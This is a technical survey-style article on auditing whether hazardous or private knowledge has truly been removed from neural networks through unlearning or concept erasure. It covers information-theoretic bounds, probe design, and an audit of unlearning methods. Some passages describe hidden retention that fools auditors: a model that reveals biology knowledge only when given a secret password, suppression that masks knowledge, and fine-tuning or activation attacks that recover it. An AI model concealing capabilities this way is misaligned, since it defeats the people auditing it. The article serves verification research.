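# Verifying that harmful information has been removed from neural representations

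## What it would mean to verify removal

Neural networks learn things from their training data that their developers don't want them to learn, such as people's private details or knowledge that would help someone build a weapon. Researchers try to remove this information after training in two ways. Concept erasure edits the signals inside a network so that a chosen attribute no longer shows up in them, while unlearning changes the trained network itself. Verifying removal means checking whether the method worked, which is difficult mainly because a network that no longer gives an answer may still contain the information.

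Suppose a developer plans to publish a language model for anyone to download, and says that it has removed the model's hazardous biology knowledge. An outside auditor has to check this before release. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) describe the defining problem of such "open-weight" models, which is that anyone can modify them and nobody can recall the copies. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) argue in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* that monitoring, output screening and revocation all depend on the developer controlling the deployment, so the developer loses all three on publication.

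According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), developers have sometimes justified publishing a model by pointing to the filtering of its training data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples of such filtering. The developers of Evo 2, a model of DNA, left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (animals, plants and fungi among them), and the developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, left out a large set of viral proteins.

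The obvious way to start an audit is to ask the model questions. WMDP-Bio is a public set of four-way multiple-choice biology questions that serves as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Suppose the model's score on it has fallen from 60% to 26%, about what random guessing would give. Chan and colleagues warn that such a drop is only a proxy for removal and does not demonstrate it. The model may have lost the knowledge, or only the tendency to produce it when asked in that format.

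### Weights, activations and bits

Training sets a neural network's weights, which are numbers (billions of them in a large language model) that stay the same from one input to the next. When the network processes a prompt, each layer combines its weights with the previous layer's output to produce a new list of numbers, called activations. The activations for a particular input make up the network's representation of that input, written X below. This representation exists only while the network is processing the input.

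A probe is a classifier trained to predict a label from a frozen network's representations, X. The label is the concept, Z, such as a person's gender or whether a passage belongs to a hazard category. Concept erasure transforms X so that predictors can no longer recover Z from it. Unlearning changes the network's weights instead. One widely used method, RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), trains the model to push its activations on hazardous text towards a random direction and keep its activations on other text unchanged.

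Information theory supplies the unit of measurement. The entropy of a label, H(Z), is the uncertainty about it in bits. A fair coin has one bit of entropy, and a question with four equally likely answers has two. Write H(Z | X) for the uncertainty that remains once someone has seen X. The mutual information is the difference:

I(X; Z) = H(Z) − H(Z | X)

*Where is the Information in a Deep Neural Network?* (Achille, Paolini and Soatto, 2019) equivalently defines mutual information as the average distance between beliefs about one variable before and after observing the other. It is never negative, and it is zero exactly when the two variables are independent. If a label has two equally common values and a probe predicts each correctly 90% of the time, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the label remain after seeing the probe's guess, so the representation carries at least 0.53 bits about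 the label. Estimating the full mutual information for vectors with thousands of coordinates is much harder than calculating this lower bound.

### Three things "removed" can mean

The developer's statement could mean that nobody can recover the concept from the network's activations. The strict form of this claim requires zero mutual information between the representation and the concept, I(X; Z) = 0. A weaker form, guardedness, requires only that no predictor in a given family, such as all linear classifiers, does better than a constant guess. For language models, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, let S stand for the meaning of the correct response, such as the answer to a question about an author. S varies from prompt to prompt, which lets them compare how much the hidden representation reveals about S with how much the output reveals.

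Removal could also mean that particular facts are no longer in the model's weights. Deeb and Roger (2024) define this exactly in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* Let Y be the answer to a question, θ the weights after training, and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. The unlearning has removed the fact if and only if the mutual information I(U(θ); Y) is 0.

The remaining possibility is a claim about the model's training history, that chosen training records have no influence on the final model. The full dataset D consists of the records to forget, D_f, and all other records, D_r. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025) defines exact unlearning as producing a model whose distribution matches that of a model trained from scratch on D_r. The definition compares distributions because training is partly random, so two runs on identical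 data end with different weights. Approximate unlearning requires only that the model be close to a retrained one, in weights or in behaviour. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) adds that matching a retrained model on a finite list of prompts does not meet the exact standard.

Information can be missing from the representations an auditor examines but present in the weights, and vice versa. A representation reflects one input at one layer, and the auditor's inputs may never activate a fact stored in the weights. Deeb and Roger object to linear probes for this reason, arguing that they may find what is in the activations but lack the power to detect what is in the weights. Conversely, if a prompt contains a paragraph about a virus, the activations will usually carry information about that virus whatever the network learned in training, since the network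 computes them from the prompt. A probe that separates virology prompts from cookery prompts may therefore be detecting only a difference between the prompts.

Removing training records is different from removing facts. Deleting a set of papers does not remove a fact that also appears in a retained textbook, and Xu and colleagues note that a convenient list of records to forget can miss some that contributed. Some privacy tests estimate whether a given document was in the training data, but Deeb and Roger consider this the wrong measure for preventing misuse, since a model can know a fact without having seen that document.

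*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, orders unlearning into three levels: suppressed behaviour, reduced influence in the representations, and "true forgetting", meaning equivalence to a model that never trained on the data. The ordering is useful, but even true forgetting would satisfy a biosecurity auditor only if the forgotten data included everything that teaches the hazard, which is a lot to assume for a capability as diffuse as "hazardous biology". *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) separates specific observed information, which a developer can in principle delete, from latent information and higher-order concepts such as an artistic style or mathematical reasoning, for which there may be no list of records at all. Someone enforcing a right to deletion mostly cares whether the model is equivalent to one that never trained on the data, while the biosecurity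 auditor mostly cares whether the weights still encode the hazardous knowledge.

### Information in a fixed object

Mutual information is hard to apply to the weights claim. The auditor has one model with fixed weights, and a fact such as the World Health Organization's founding in 1948 is also fixed. Something that cannot vary has zero entropy, so it has zero mutual information with anything else. Under a literal reading of the definition, every fact would therefore count as removed from every model. Achille and colleagues observe that mutual information can also be infinite, as it is between a trained network's input and output when the output is a deterministic function of the input. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) point out in *How much do language models memorize?* that, in practice, nobody can measure the entropy of a single model or a single dataset.

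One solution is to treat the facts as random draws. In Deeb and Roger's example, a coin toss settles whether the WHO began in 1948 or 1949, the world's documents record the result, and a developer then trains a model and applies unlearning to it. If the final weights in the 1948 worlds are statistically indistinguishable from those in the 1949 worlds, the weights contain no information about the year. They may still vary between runs because training is random, as long as the variation does not depend on the year.

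Their definition covers only questions whose answers are practically impossible to guess. For example, general knowledge is enough to tell that the WHO was not founded a million years ago, and no unlearning method should have to remove that knowledge. Since nobody can rerun history to observe many possible worlds, they use many independent facts instead. If an attacker recovers facts that it was never given and could not have guessed, the mutual information must be high.

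The same approach works for whole records. *The Information Complexity of Learning Tasks, their Structure and their Distance* (2019) measures the Shannon information in the weights by treating them as a random function of a random dataset. *On information captured by neural networks* (2023) isolates one record's contribution by averaging over the other records that could have replaced it. Computing that average would require very many training runs, so the paper instead trains on the dataset without that record.

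The other solution is to compare the unlearned model with a reference model, which is trained without the material that was meant to be removed. The reference model's score shows the auditor how well a model can do without that material. Suppose a model that never saw the hazardous documents scores 33% on WMDP-Bio, because ordinary biology lets it eliminate some wrong answers. Then a score of 33% from the unlearned model is no evidence that hazardous knowledge remains. A score of 26% would be slightly odd, since it would suggest that the unlearning is steering the model away from answers it could have worked out. O'Brien and colleagues have published a family of models, each with 6.9 billion weights, trained on filtered and unfiltered data, which allows such comparisons at that size.

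Most models have no otherwise identical counterpart trained without the harmful data. Deeb and Roger regard filtering the data and repeating the training as impractical at the scale of current datasets, and it is unclear what to filter out when nobody knows which records taught the capability. Researchers therefore also use other comparison models. Maiwald and colleagues, for example, count a capability as recovered once the filtered model performs as well as an unfiltered one.

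Morris and colleagues use a larger model, trained on much broader data, to estimate how much of a text can be predicted from general patterns. They count as memorised only the extra bits saved when the model under study also helps compress the text. For instance, a model that completes an arithmetic problem from its training data need not have memorised the answer.

### Showing presence and showing absence

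An auditor can show that information is present by finding one method that recovers it, but to show that it is absent, she would have to rule out every method, including those nobody has thought of yet. This asymmetry affects almost every measurement of removal. Deeb and Roger point out that nobody can try every jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's restrictions), so others may work even if the ones tested fail.

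A recovery counts only if the information came from the model. Morris and colleagues point out that people can coerce language models into producing almost any string, so producing the right words is not enough. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) applies a similar standard to recovered detectors. Making a suppressed output rise again proves little unless it rises for inputs that contain the attribute and stays low for the rest. In general, the recovery method must do better with the model than without it, on answers that nobody supplied to the method during the recovery.

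A failed attempt to recover the information can still be evidence that it was removed. The evidence is stronger the more likely the method was to succeed had the information been there. The auditor can check this by running the same method on the original model, before unlearning. If the method fails there too, its failure on the unlearned model provides no evidence of removal.

A failure is also ambiguous because it has at least three possible explanations. Two are that the information is absent and that it is present but unused. Reisizadeh and colleagues show how easily the second can happen. The last layer of a language model turns the final representation into one score per possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so moving the representation along a direction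 that adds the same amount to every score does not change the output, however much the position along that direction reveals about S. A developer could produce this state by altering only the last layer. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning, has a category for methods that aim only at suppression, which can act on the prompt, the hidden state or the output scores.

Finally, the information may be present but hard to extract. Suppose a representation consists of two independent fair coin tosses, and the label is whether they match. Neither toss alone helps predict the label, but together they determine it. In the extreme case of encryption, the scrambled text may determine the message, but nobody without the key can recover it in a reasonable time. A dishonest developer might similarly build a model that reveals its knowledge of biology only when given a secret password. Mutual information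 counts all of this information in full, because its definition places no limit on the recipient's skill or computing power. Usable information, the part that a stated family of predictors can extract, is often closer to what the auditor needs. If extracting the biology is harder than learning it from published papers, what remains may not matter much for security, but the claim that the facts are gone would still be false.

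### The four parts of a certificate

Since no one can test every method of recovery, a defensible claim of absence has to state its own limits. A certificate is a bound on what any reader in a stated class can recover, where a "reader" is any procedure for extracting the information, from a linear probe to a fine-tuning run. With confidence 1 − δ, every reader f in the class F satisfies

accuracy of f on D ≤ baseline + ε

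where the baseline is the score of a constant guess or of a reference model. The certificate's parts are the reader class F, the data distribution D, the tolerance ε and the confidence 1 − δ. It also rests on assumptions, for instance that the test questions are independent draws from D.

The reader class usually matters most. A bound for linear probes at one layer doesn't cover deeper classifiers, and a bound for any reader of frozen activations doesn't cover someone who fine-tunes the weights, which is the first concern for a published model. The distribution matters because a model that fails multiple-choice questions in English may still correctly answer free-form questions or questions in French.

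The size of the test limits how small a tolerance an auditor can certify at a given confidence level. On 1,000 four-way questions, a reader that only guesses will score 25% on average, with a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points. Even if the auditor measures exactly 25%, her one-sided 95% upper limit is about 27.3%, which is too high to certify a tolerance of two points above chance. She would need about 1,300 questions to do that, even for a single reader chosen in advance. If she tries many readers, the best score will be partly due to luck, so she has to widen the bound.

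Xu and colleagues propose a rule for empirical removal claims that comes close to this. The residual influence must stay below a threshold on every declared route by which the information could come out, under every declared kind of access or attack, and at every declared time after unlearning. Evaluators set the thresholds and the rules for handling uncertainty before they judge success. A missing test leaves the claim unsupported. Xu and colleagues also require that the model keep its other abilities, since a network that outputs noise could pass any removal test.

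## Estimating mutual information

A certificate covers only the readers in its stated class, so an auditor would prefer a single number that covers every reader. Mutual information is such a number, but she has to estimate it from a finite sample, say 10,000 prompts with their activations and labels. The usual estimators err in both directions. If the estimate is too high, she fails a representation that no longer contains the concept, and if it is too low, she passes one that still does.

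### Estimates that are too high

The simplest method, the plug-in estimate, sorts the representations into bins, counts how often each label occurs in each bin, and treats those frequencies as the true probabilities. When the concept is absent, the estimate is too high, because chance makes the labels in some bins unevenly split. Suppose a bin holds ten samples and the label is a fair coin toss unrelated to the representation. The bin will contain exactly five of each label only about a quarter of the time, and any other split raises the estimate.

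With Kx bins, Kz possible labels and N samples, the average excess is about

(Kx − 1)(Kz − 1) / 2N nats

where a nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits. The formula comes from a classical result in statistics. If X and Z are independent, 2N times the plug-in estimate approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with (Kx − 1)(Kz − 1) degrees of freedom, and the mean of that distribution equals its degrees of freedom. With 1,000 bins, a binary concept and 10,000 samples, the excess is 999/20,000 nats, or about 0.07 bits, when the truth is zero. The standard deviation is only about 0.003 bits, so an auditor who repeated the whole experiment would get nearly the same wrong answer.

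Finer bins increase the upward bias in the estimate. In a space with thousands of coordinates, almost every prompt lands in its own bin. Each bin then contains only one label, so the estimate equals the full entropy of the label, whatever the true mutual information is. Coarser bins reduce this bias but discard information. McAllester and Stratos (2020), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, show that the mutual information of continuous variables is the limit of ever finer binnings, and that no binning can exceed it. An estimate from coarse bins and a small sample therefore has two errors of opposite sign, and the auditor doesn't know which is larger.

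She can at least measure the upward bias by shuffling the labels at random, which breaks any link with X, and recalculating the mutual information. In the example, the shuffled labels would also give about 0.07 bits, so the original 0.07 was not evidence of a leak.

### Estimates that are too low

Since binning fails for activations, researchers have turned to estimators that train a neural network. These start from the fact that mutual information measures how far real pairs (a representation with its own label) differ from shuffled pairs (a representation with a random label). For any bounded scoring function f, the Donsker–Varadhan inequality gives

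I(X; Z) ≥ average of f over real pairs − ln(average of e^f over shuffled pairs)

The best f makes the two sides equal. The mutual information neural estimator (MINE) trains a network to maximize the right-hand side. Contrastive estimators train a network to pick the true partner of x out of k candidates. Their bound can't exceed ln k nats, because even picking correctly every time is evidence of only that much mutual information.

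These methods tend to underestimate mutual information because an imperfect network gives a value below the truth. McAllester and Stratos measured the error on pairs of 128-dimensional Gaussian variables, for which a formula gives the exact answer. They trained each estimator on batches of 128 samples and tuned its settings towards the correct value, which an auditor would not know. When the true value was 18.4 nats, MINE gave 9.4 and the contrastive estimator gave 4.8. When it was 106.3 nats, MINE gave 34.6 and the contrastive estimator gave 4.85, which is the natural logarithm of the batch size.

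The inequality holds for true averages, but sample averages can violate it. A flexible network can learn to give a high score F to every real pair in the sample and zero to every shuffled one, which makes the right-hand side equal to F even if the labels are pure noise. The average of e^f is also very sensitive to rare pairs with high scores. If such pairs make up 1/N of the shuffled distribution, N draws will miss them all at least a quarter of the time, and a bound that allows for this can't exceed ln N. The original paper on MINE claimed that a moderate number of samples guarantees accuracy, but McAllester and Stratos traced the claim to a misapplied inequality.

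They propose a different estimator, which fits one model to predict X alone and another to predict X from its partner, then subtracts the second model's loss from the first's. It gave 18.4 and 104.2 nats in the two Gaussian tests. The estimate is neither an upper nor a lower bound, because it is the difference between two overestimates. It gave 120 bits on pairs of related news articles and −2.4 bits on randomly shuffled pairs, whose true mutual information is near zero. An error of 2.4 bits is small relative to 120 bits, but it is more than twice the 1 bit of information that a binary concept can contain.

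For a binary concept, it makes more sense to compute the mutual information as H(Z) − H(Z | X). The entropy of the label, H(Z), is easy to estimate accurately, and a trained probe's average loss on fresh data is an upper bound on H(Z | X), up to sampling error. Subtracting that loss from H(Z) therefore gives a lower bound on the mutual information, up to the same error.

### A ceiling on every lower bound

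Better engineering can't remove the shortfall at high values. McAllester and Stratos consider any rule B that turns N samples into a number which, for every possible distribution, is no higher than the true mutual information with probability at least 99%. They prove that for every distribution, and for any N of at least 50, the rule gives

B ≤ 2 ln N + 5 nats

with probability at least 96%.

Binning reduces the continuous case to the discrete one, where the mutual information between X and any other variable is at most the entropy of X. A lower bound on the mutual information is therefore also a lower bound on the entropy, so the proof only has to show that N samples are not enough to establish that the entropy is large.

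We can trim any distribution p that has a huge number of possible values. The trimmed copy keeps the probabilities of the kN² most probable values, for some number k, and spreads the remaining probability evenly over the next kN² most probable values. The copy has only 2kN² possible values, so its entropy is at most ln(2kN²).

Under both p and the copy, each value in the tail has probability at most 1/(kN²). By the calculation behind the birthday paradox, the chance that N draws contain any tail value twice is at most about 1/(2k). If no tail value repeats, the pattern of repeats in the sample has the same distribution under p and under the copy. Entropy doesn't depend on how the values are labelled, so this pattern is the only evidence about it in the sample. A valid B must stay below ln(2kN²) on the copy 99% of the time, so it must do so nearly as often on p, however large the entropy of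 p is. With k = 34, the failure probabilities total just under 4%, and ln(2kN²) is about 2 ln N + 4.2, which is within the stated ceiling.

Proving that two variables share 100 nats of information would require at least 4 × 10²⁰ samples. An auditor who wanted to measure all the information a representation contains about S, the meaning of the correct response, could face this problem because that information could amount to hundreds of bits.

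The theorem's limit hardly matters for a binary concept. With 10,000 samples the limit is about 34 bits, while a binary concept carries at most one bit and a hazard label with sixteen categories carries at most four. The theorem also restricts only how much information an auditor can prove is present, and she would fail the model long before reaching 34 bits. To certify removal, she needs an upper bound on the true mutual information.

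### Why samples give no useful upper bound

An upper bound on I(X; Z) requires a lower bound on H(Z | X), the uncertainty about Z that remains for the best possible predictor given X. A failed probe doesn't provide this lower bound, because a better predictor might succeed. McAllester and Stratos compare a lower bound on entropy to a proof that even a superintelligent model couldn't predict the data better, and they aren't surprised that we can't produce such proofs.

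The impossibility has a short derivation for a binary concept. Suppose X takes M equally likely values, where M is very large, and compare two worlds. In the coin world, each sample's label is a fresh toss of a fair coin, so the mutual information is zero. In the table world, a fair coin is tossed once for each of the M values and the results are recorded in a table, which gives the label for every sample. The representation then determines the label, and the mutual information is about one bit.

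An auditor who doesn't know the table draws N labelled samples. If no value of X repeats, the labels look like independent fair coin tosses in both worlds. With M possible values of X, the chance of a repeat is at most N²/2M. For M = 2⁶⁴, which is small for a vector with thousands of coordinates, the chance of a repeat among 10,000 samples is less than one in 300 billion.

Let U be an upper bound that holds with 99% probability for every distribution. For each possible table, U must be about one bit at least 99% of the time, so this also holds on average over all tables. Averaged this way, samples from the table world are indistinguishable from samples from the coin world. U must therefore be about one bit 99% of the time in the coin world, where the true mutual information is zero. The auditor already knew that a binary label carries at most one bit, so the samples have not improved her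 bound.

The same construction works when x only partly determines the label. If the label is 1 for 70% of the samples at some value x, we set the table's entry for x to 1 with probability 70%. A distribution-free upper bound is therefore never much lower than H(Z), whatever the real distribution.

Very likely, no trained network stores biology in a random table, but a certificate that relies on this assumption has to state it. Assuming that the network is simple wouldn't be enough to rule the table out, because short programs called pseudorandom functions produce output that no known method can distinguish from a random table in a reasonable time without the key.

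### The same limit in statistics

Statisticians have proved several versions of this result. Barber (2020) proved the closest one, in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, for confidence intervals on the probability that a binary label is 1 given the features. If no single value of the features has positive probability, an interval that is valid for every distribution must also contain the label itself, 0 or 1, with the same confidence. If the label is a fair coin toss, a 99% interval must therefore contain both 0 and 1 at least 98% of the time, at any sample size, so it can't rule out that the features determine the label completely.

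*Distribution-free inference for regression* (Lee and Barber, 2021) shows that the intervals can't shrink to a point once X has far more than N² effective values, meaning the number of values needed to cover most of its probability. The limit doesn't apply to representations with few effective values. Where it does apply, knowing the exact distribution of X doesn't help, so running the model on billions of unlabelled prompts to map out its activations wouldn't help either, because unlabelled prompts contain no information about how labels depend on activations.

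If X can take only finitely many values, enough labelled data would distinguish zero mutual information from mutual information of at least ε, but the amount needed grows quickly with the number of values. Seyfried, Sen and Tomamichel (2025) worked out this amount, up to logarithmic factors, in *Testing (Conditional) Mutual Information*. For a binary concept and a fixed ε, it grows at least as fast as the two-thirds power of the number of values, so 2⁶⁴ values would require trillions of labelled prompts.

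Antos, Devroye and Györfi proved in 1999 that no estimator of the Bayes error, the lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve, has a guaranteed speed of convergence. Devroye, Schäfer and colleagues (2003), in *The estimation problem of minimum mean squared error*, extended the theorem to the lowest possible squared error. For any estimator and any sequence of error tolerances that shrinks to zero, however slowly, some distribution makes the estimator's expected error exceed the tolerance at infinitely many sample sizes. They conclude that confidence bands for the minimum error require further assumptions.

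Assuming smoothness restores a guarantee. If the expected label changes at a limited rate as X changes, Devroye and colleagues give an estimator whose error bound shrinks in proportion to N^(−2/d), where N is the number of samples and d, the number of coordinates, is at least five. For a representation with 4,096 coordinates, halving that bound would require 2²⁰⁴⁸ times as many samples. An auditor would need a much stronger assumption, such as that the concept depends on only a few directions in the representation.

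Bücher and Dette (2024), in *On the lack of weak continuity of Chatterjee's correlation coefficient*, show the asymmetry in a single interval. Chatterjee's coefficient is 0 when two variables are independent and 1 when the first determines the second. To see how one extreme can imitate the other, put all the probability on the diagonal of a square, cut the square into thin vertical strips and shuffle them. One variable still determines the other exactly, but with enough strips the points look evenly scattered. As a result, any 95% confidence interval that is valid for all continuous distributions, and whose endpoints vary continuously with the data, must stretch from the true value all the way up to 1 at least 90% of the time. Its lower end can be informative, but its upper end can't. (The result doesn't cover intervals that promise 95% coverage only in the limit, for each distribution separately.)

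### Testing for independence

An auditor can still prove that a leak exists. *Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable* (Sutherland, 2026) includes a proof that, for any chosen false-alarm rate, there is a test of independence that stays below that rate at every sample size and detects any dependence given enough data. The amount of data needed has no general upper limit, so a test that finds no dependence in 10,000 samples hasn't shown independence.

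Because activations also carry information about the prompt's own content, the auditor may want to test whether X contains information about Z beyond what is in the prompt, W. This is a test of conditional independence. Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, prove that for continuous variables a valid test of conditional independence has no power against any alternative, meaning that it detects a real dependence no more often than it raises a false alarm. Any apparent link between X and Z might come from some detail of W too fine for the measurements to show, so without assumptions the auditor cannot prove even that the additional information is present.

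Most practical tests guarantee only that, for each distribution, the false-alarm rate approaches its target as the sample grows. Sutherland shows that tests with this weaker guarantee can have some power against every kind of dependence, but that for each test there are dependent distributions on which its detection rate stays arbitrarily close to the false-alarm rate. This difficulty disappears if W takes only a limited number of values, such as topics from a list. The auditor can then test for plain independence within each topic, although this ignores differences between prompts on the same topic.

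### Invertible edits remove nothing

Samples alone can't establish that an edit removed a concept, but the form of the edit can sometimes establish that it didn't. Suppose a developer applies a transformation T to every representation, and T is invertible, so that someone who has T(X) could work out X. Then

I(T(X); Z) = I(X; Z)

Processing data can't add information about Z, so I(T(X); Z) is at most I(X; Z). Applying the inverse of T to T(X) recovers X, so by the same reasoning I(X; Z) is at most I(T(X); Z). The two are therefore equal.

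Rotating the representation, adding a fixed vector to it, permuting its coordinates with a secret key, and shrinking it are all invertible. Suppose a model encodes gender along one coordinate and the developer divides that coordinate by 1,000. A probe trained with the usual penalty on large weights will probably fail, but anyone can recover the original by multiplying by 1,000, unless rounding has destroyed it.

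Ozair, Lynch and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning*, consider this invariance a drawback for training useful representations, and replace mutual information with a measure that depends on the distances between data points. For verifying removal, the invariance is an advantage, because under a distance-based measure, shrinking every activation towards zero would look like removal.

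To remove information, an edit has to merge representations that used to be different, or add noise that makes them overlap. Pushing activations towards a random direction, as RMU does, removes no information if the small remaining differences between them still identify the original inputs. Merging isn't sufficient, since deleting one coordinate removes no information if the other coordinates contain a copy of it.

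### From bits to accuracy

An auditor who did have an upper bound in bits would want to know what it implies for an attacker. Fano's inequality provides the conversion. Suppose a reader guesses a binary label from X and is wrong with probability e. Anyone who knows the guess, and whether it was right, knows the label. The uncertainty about the label given X is therefore no more than the uncertainty about whether the guess was right:

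H(Z | X) ≤ h(e), where h(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

If the two labels are equally common, H(Z | X) equals 1 − I(X; Z), so h(e) is at least 1 − I(X; Z). If the mutual information is 0.0072 bits, h(e) is at least 0.9928, so any reader has an error rate of at least 45%.

When the mutual information is small, the highest possible accuracy is roughly 50% plus 59 percentage points times the square root of the information in bits. Because of the square root, even a small amount of information can allow high accuracy, and lowering the limit from 55% to 51% requires cutting the information by a factor of 25, to about 0.0003 bits. The plug-in bias of 0.07 bits when the true information is zero would correspond to an accuracy of up to 66%. To certify a limit of 55%, an auditor would need an estimation error well under a tenth of that bias.

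Both figures are averages over inputs, so they can be low even when the representation fully reveals the label for a few inputs. If it revealed the label for 0.72% of prompts and nothing about the rest, the mutual information would again be 0.0072 bits. Overall accuracy would be only 50.4%, but a person whose records were among the 0.72% would have no protection.

### An audit in bits

*Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (Goel, Ritter and Gurevych, 2026) applies mutual information to unlearned language models. The same inputs go through the original ("base") model and the unlearned one, producing representations B and U. A label Z records whether an input belongs to the forget set, the data the model was supposed to unlearn.

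They divide what B and U together reveal about Z into four parts. One part is only in B, which they call unlearned knowledge. Another is in both B and U, and is their measure of residual knowledge. The remaining parts are information found only in U and information that emerges only from combining the two. By definition,

I(Z; B) = unlearned knowledge + residual knowledge

I(Z; U) = information only in U + residual knowledge

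The residual part was estimated by training two logistic regressions to predict Z, one from B and one from U, both at the final layer, with a penalty whenever the two disagreed. The residual knowledge is H(Z) minus their average loss, which makes it a form of usable information.

The main experiments used TOFU, a benchmark of 200 fictitious author profiles, and models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families with 7 to 9 billion weights. Gradient ascent trains the model to do worse on the data to be forgotten (the forget set), and gradient difference combines this with ordinary training on the other data. NPO and SimNPO treat the answers to be forgotten as rejected responses in preference training. TOFU's own score, forget quality, measures how closely the model's behaviour matches that of a model retrained without the forget set. The results for Llama follow, with the sum of the two information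 figures added.

| Method | Forget quality | Unlearned (bits) | Residual (bits) | Sum (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.55 | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Gradient difference | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| NPO | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| SimNPO | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.81 |
| RMU | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.08 | 0.89 |
| Retrained without the forget set | 1.00 | not given | 0.002 | – |

The retrained model is the reference. If the classifiers were detecting only differences between the texts, the retrained model would also have scored well above zero. It scored 0.002 bits, so the 0.41 bits left by gradient ascent probably come from training on the forget set.

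The two columns in each row should sum to I(Z; B), which depends only on the base model and the inputs and so should be the same in every row. Instead, the sums rise from 0.63 to 0.89 bits. Random variation between training runs wouldn't explain this, because the same increase appears in the other models, in the smaller models of the appendix and on MUSE, a benchmark of news articles and Harry Potter material. In every case, gradient ascent has the lowest sum or close to it, and RMU has the highest. The paper and its appendices don't explain the increase, but the values in at least one column must not match their definition. The gap of 0.26 bits is more than three times RMU's whole residual, so the figures are better evidence for the ranking of the methods than for the number of bits.

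Some outside evidence supports the ranking. Goel and colleagues attacked the unlearned models by fine-tuning them on a few harmless samples and, separately, by suppressing a direction in their activations. Residual knowledge correlated with attack success at 0.60 to 0.71 for fine-tuning and 0.45 to 0.56 for suppression. A standard test of whether a text was in the training data did worse in every comparison.

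They also use the two classifiers as a safeguard. The system refuses to answer when both classifiers predict with high confidence that a query concerns the forget set. This raised RMU's forget quality from 0.72 to 0.83 on Llama, with little loss of general ability. However, one of the classifiers reads the base model's activations, so the operator has to keep running the model that still contains the data. This is hard to reconcile with a duty to delete it, and the safeguard doesn't protect a model that anyone can download.

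Goel and colleagues acknowledge that their estimator gives only a lower bound, but defend it because the purpose of an audit is to detect risk. If the lower bound is high, the true amount is at least as high, so the model fails the audit. This reasoning is correct if the auditor evaluates the classifiers on data they weren't trained on. The 0.41 bits measured after gradient ascent are good evidence that the method failed to remove the harmful information.

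The defence doesn't work for passing a model, because an auditor then needs an upper bound on I(Z; U). RMU's 0.08 bits are not an upper bound. They show only that two linear classifiers forced to agree could extract little from the final layer, and nonlinear classifiers or earlier layers might yield more. The residual also leaves out information that is only in U. Unlearning may add to that information, since a method that treats the forget set differently from other text can mark the set's members. The paper's version of Fano's inequality doesn't help either, because its lower bound on the error rate for a binary label is zero or negative.

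Goel and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations section that the method offers no certified guarantee, but elsewhere they suggest that a residual close to zero could serve as a "robust certificate of unlearning". The random table is a counterexample. Logistic regression would find nothing in it, and the residual would be zero, even though the representation completely determined the label.

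## Training classifiers to find the information

Since samples can't bound what every possible reader could extract, most researchers measure only how well a particular trained classifier, called a probe, predicts the concept from the representation. Probes take little compute, and most studies of concept erasure rely on them. Their scores can mislead, because a probe can fail on a representation that contains the concept or score well by picking up something else.

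### How a probe works

Suppose an auditor runs 12,000 labelled prompts through a network and saves the activations at one layer for each prompt. She trains the probe on the activations from 10,000 prompts and tests it on the other 2,000, because a flexible probe can memorise its training data.

A linear probe for a binary concept adds up the coordinates of x with learned weights w and a constant b, then converts the sum to a probability:

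P(z = 1 | x) = σ(w · x + b), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Training adjusts w and b to minimise the cross-entropy loss, the average of −ln(the probability the probe gives to the correct label). The boundary between the two labels is flat, so a linear probe can't learn whether two coin tosses match.

A neural probe can learn curved boundaries. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) tests a version with one hidden layer, which computes softmax(W₂ g(W₁x)), where W₁ and W₂ are learned matrices and g replaces negative numbers with zero. A kernel machine instead compares x with stored training examples and takes a weighted vote. With the common RBF kernel, the similarity of x and x′ is exp(−γ‖x − x′‖²), and a larger γ makes the vote depend more on nearby examples. The nearest-neighbours method assigns x the most common label among the k closest training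 examples.

These methods fail in different circumstances. A neural probe fails when gradient descent doesn't find good weights. Kernel machines and nearest neighbours rely on distances between vectors, so they do badly when the concept affects only directions in which the vectors hardly vary.

The auditor compares the probe's accuracy with the majority rate, which is the accuracy of always guessing the most common label. Accuracy can miss a leak when one label is more common. Suppose 63% of tweets have label A, and the probability of A given the representation varies between 55% and 71%. The best guess is then always A, so no probe can beat 63%, even though the representation carries information about the label that the cross-entropy loss would reveal.

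### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) gave probing a formal target in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. Let V be a family of predictors, and let f[x](z) be the probability that predictor f assigns to label z after receiving x. Then

H_V(Z | X) = the lowest average of −log f[x](z) that any f in V achieves

H_V(Z) = the same quantity when the predictors receive no x

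I_V(X → Z) = H_V(Z) − H_V(Z | X)

The last line defines usable information. The family V must allow predictors to ignore x, so usable information is never negative. It is zero for every family if X and Z are independent, and it equals mutual information if V contains every function. If it is zero for a smaller family, the representation is guarded against that family under log loss.

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) point out in *Conditional probing* that ordinary probing estimates this quantity. Training searches V for the best predictor, and the loss on fresh data estimates how well it predicts. If training doesn't find the best predictor, probing underestimates the quantity.

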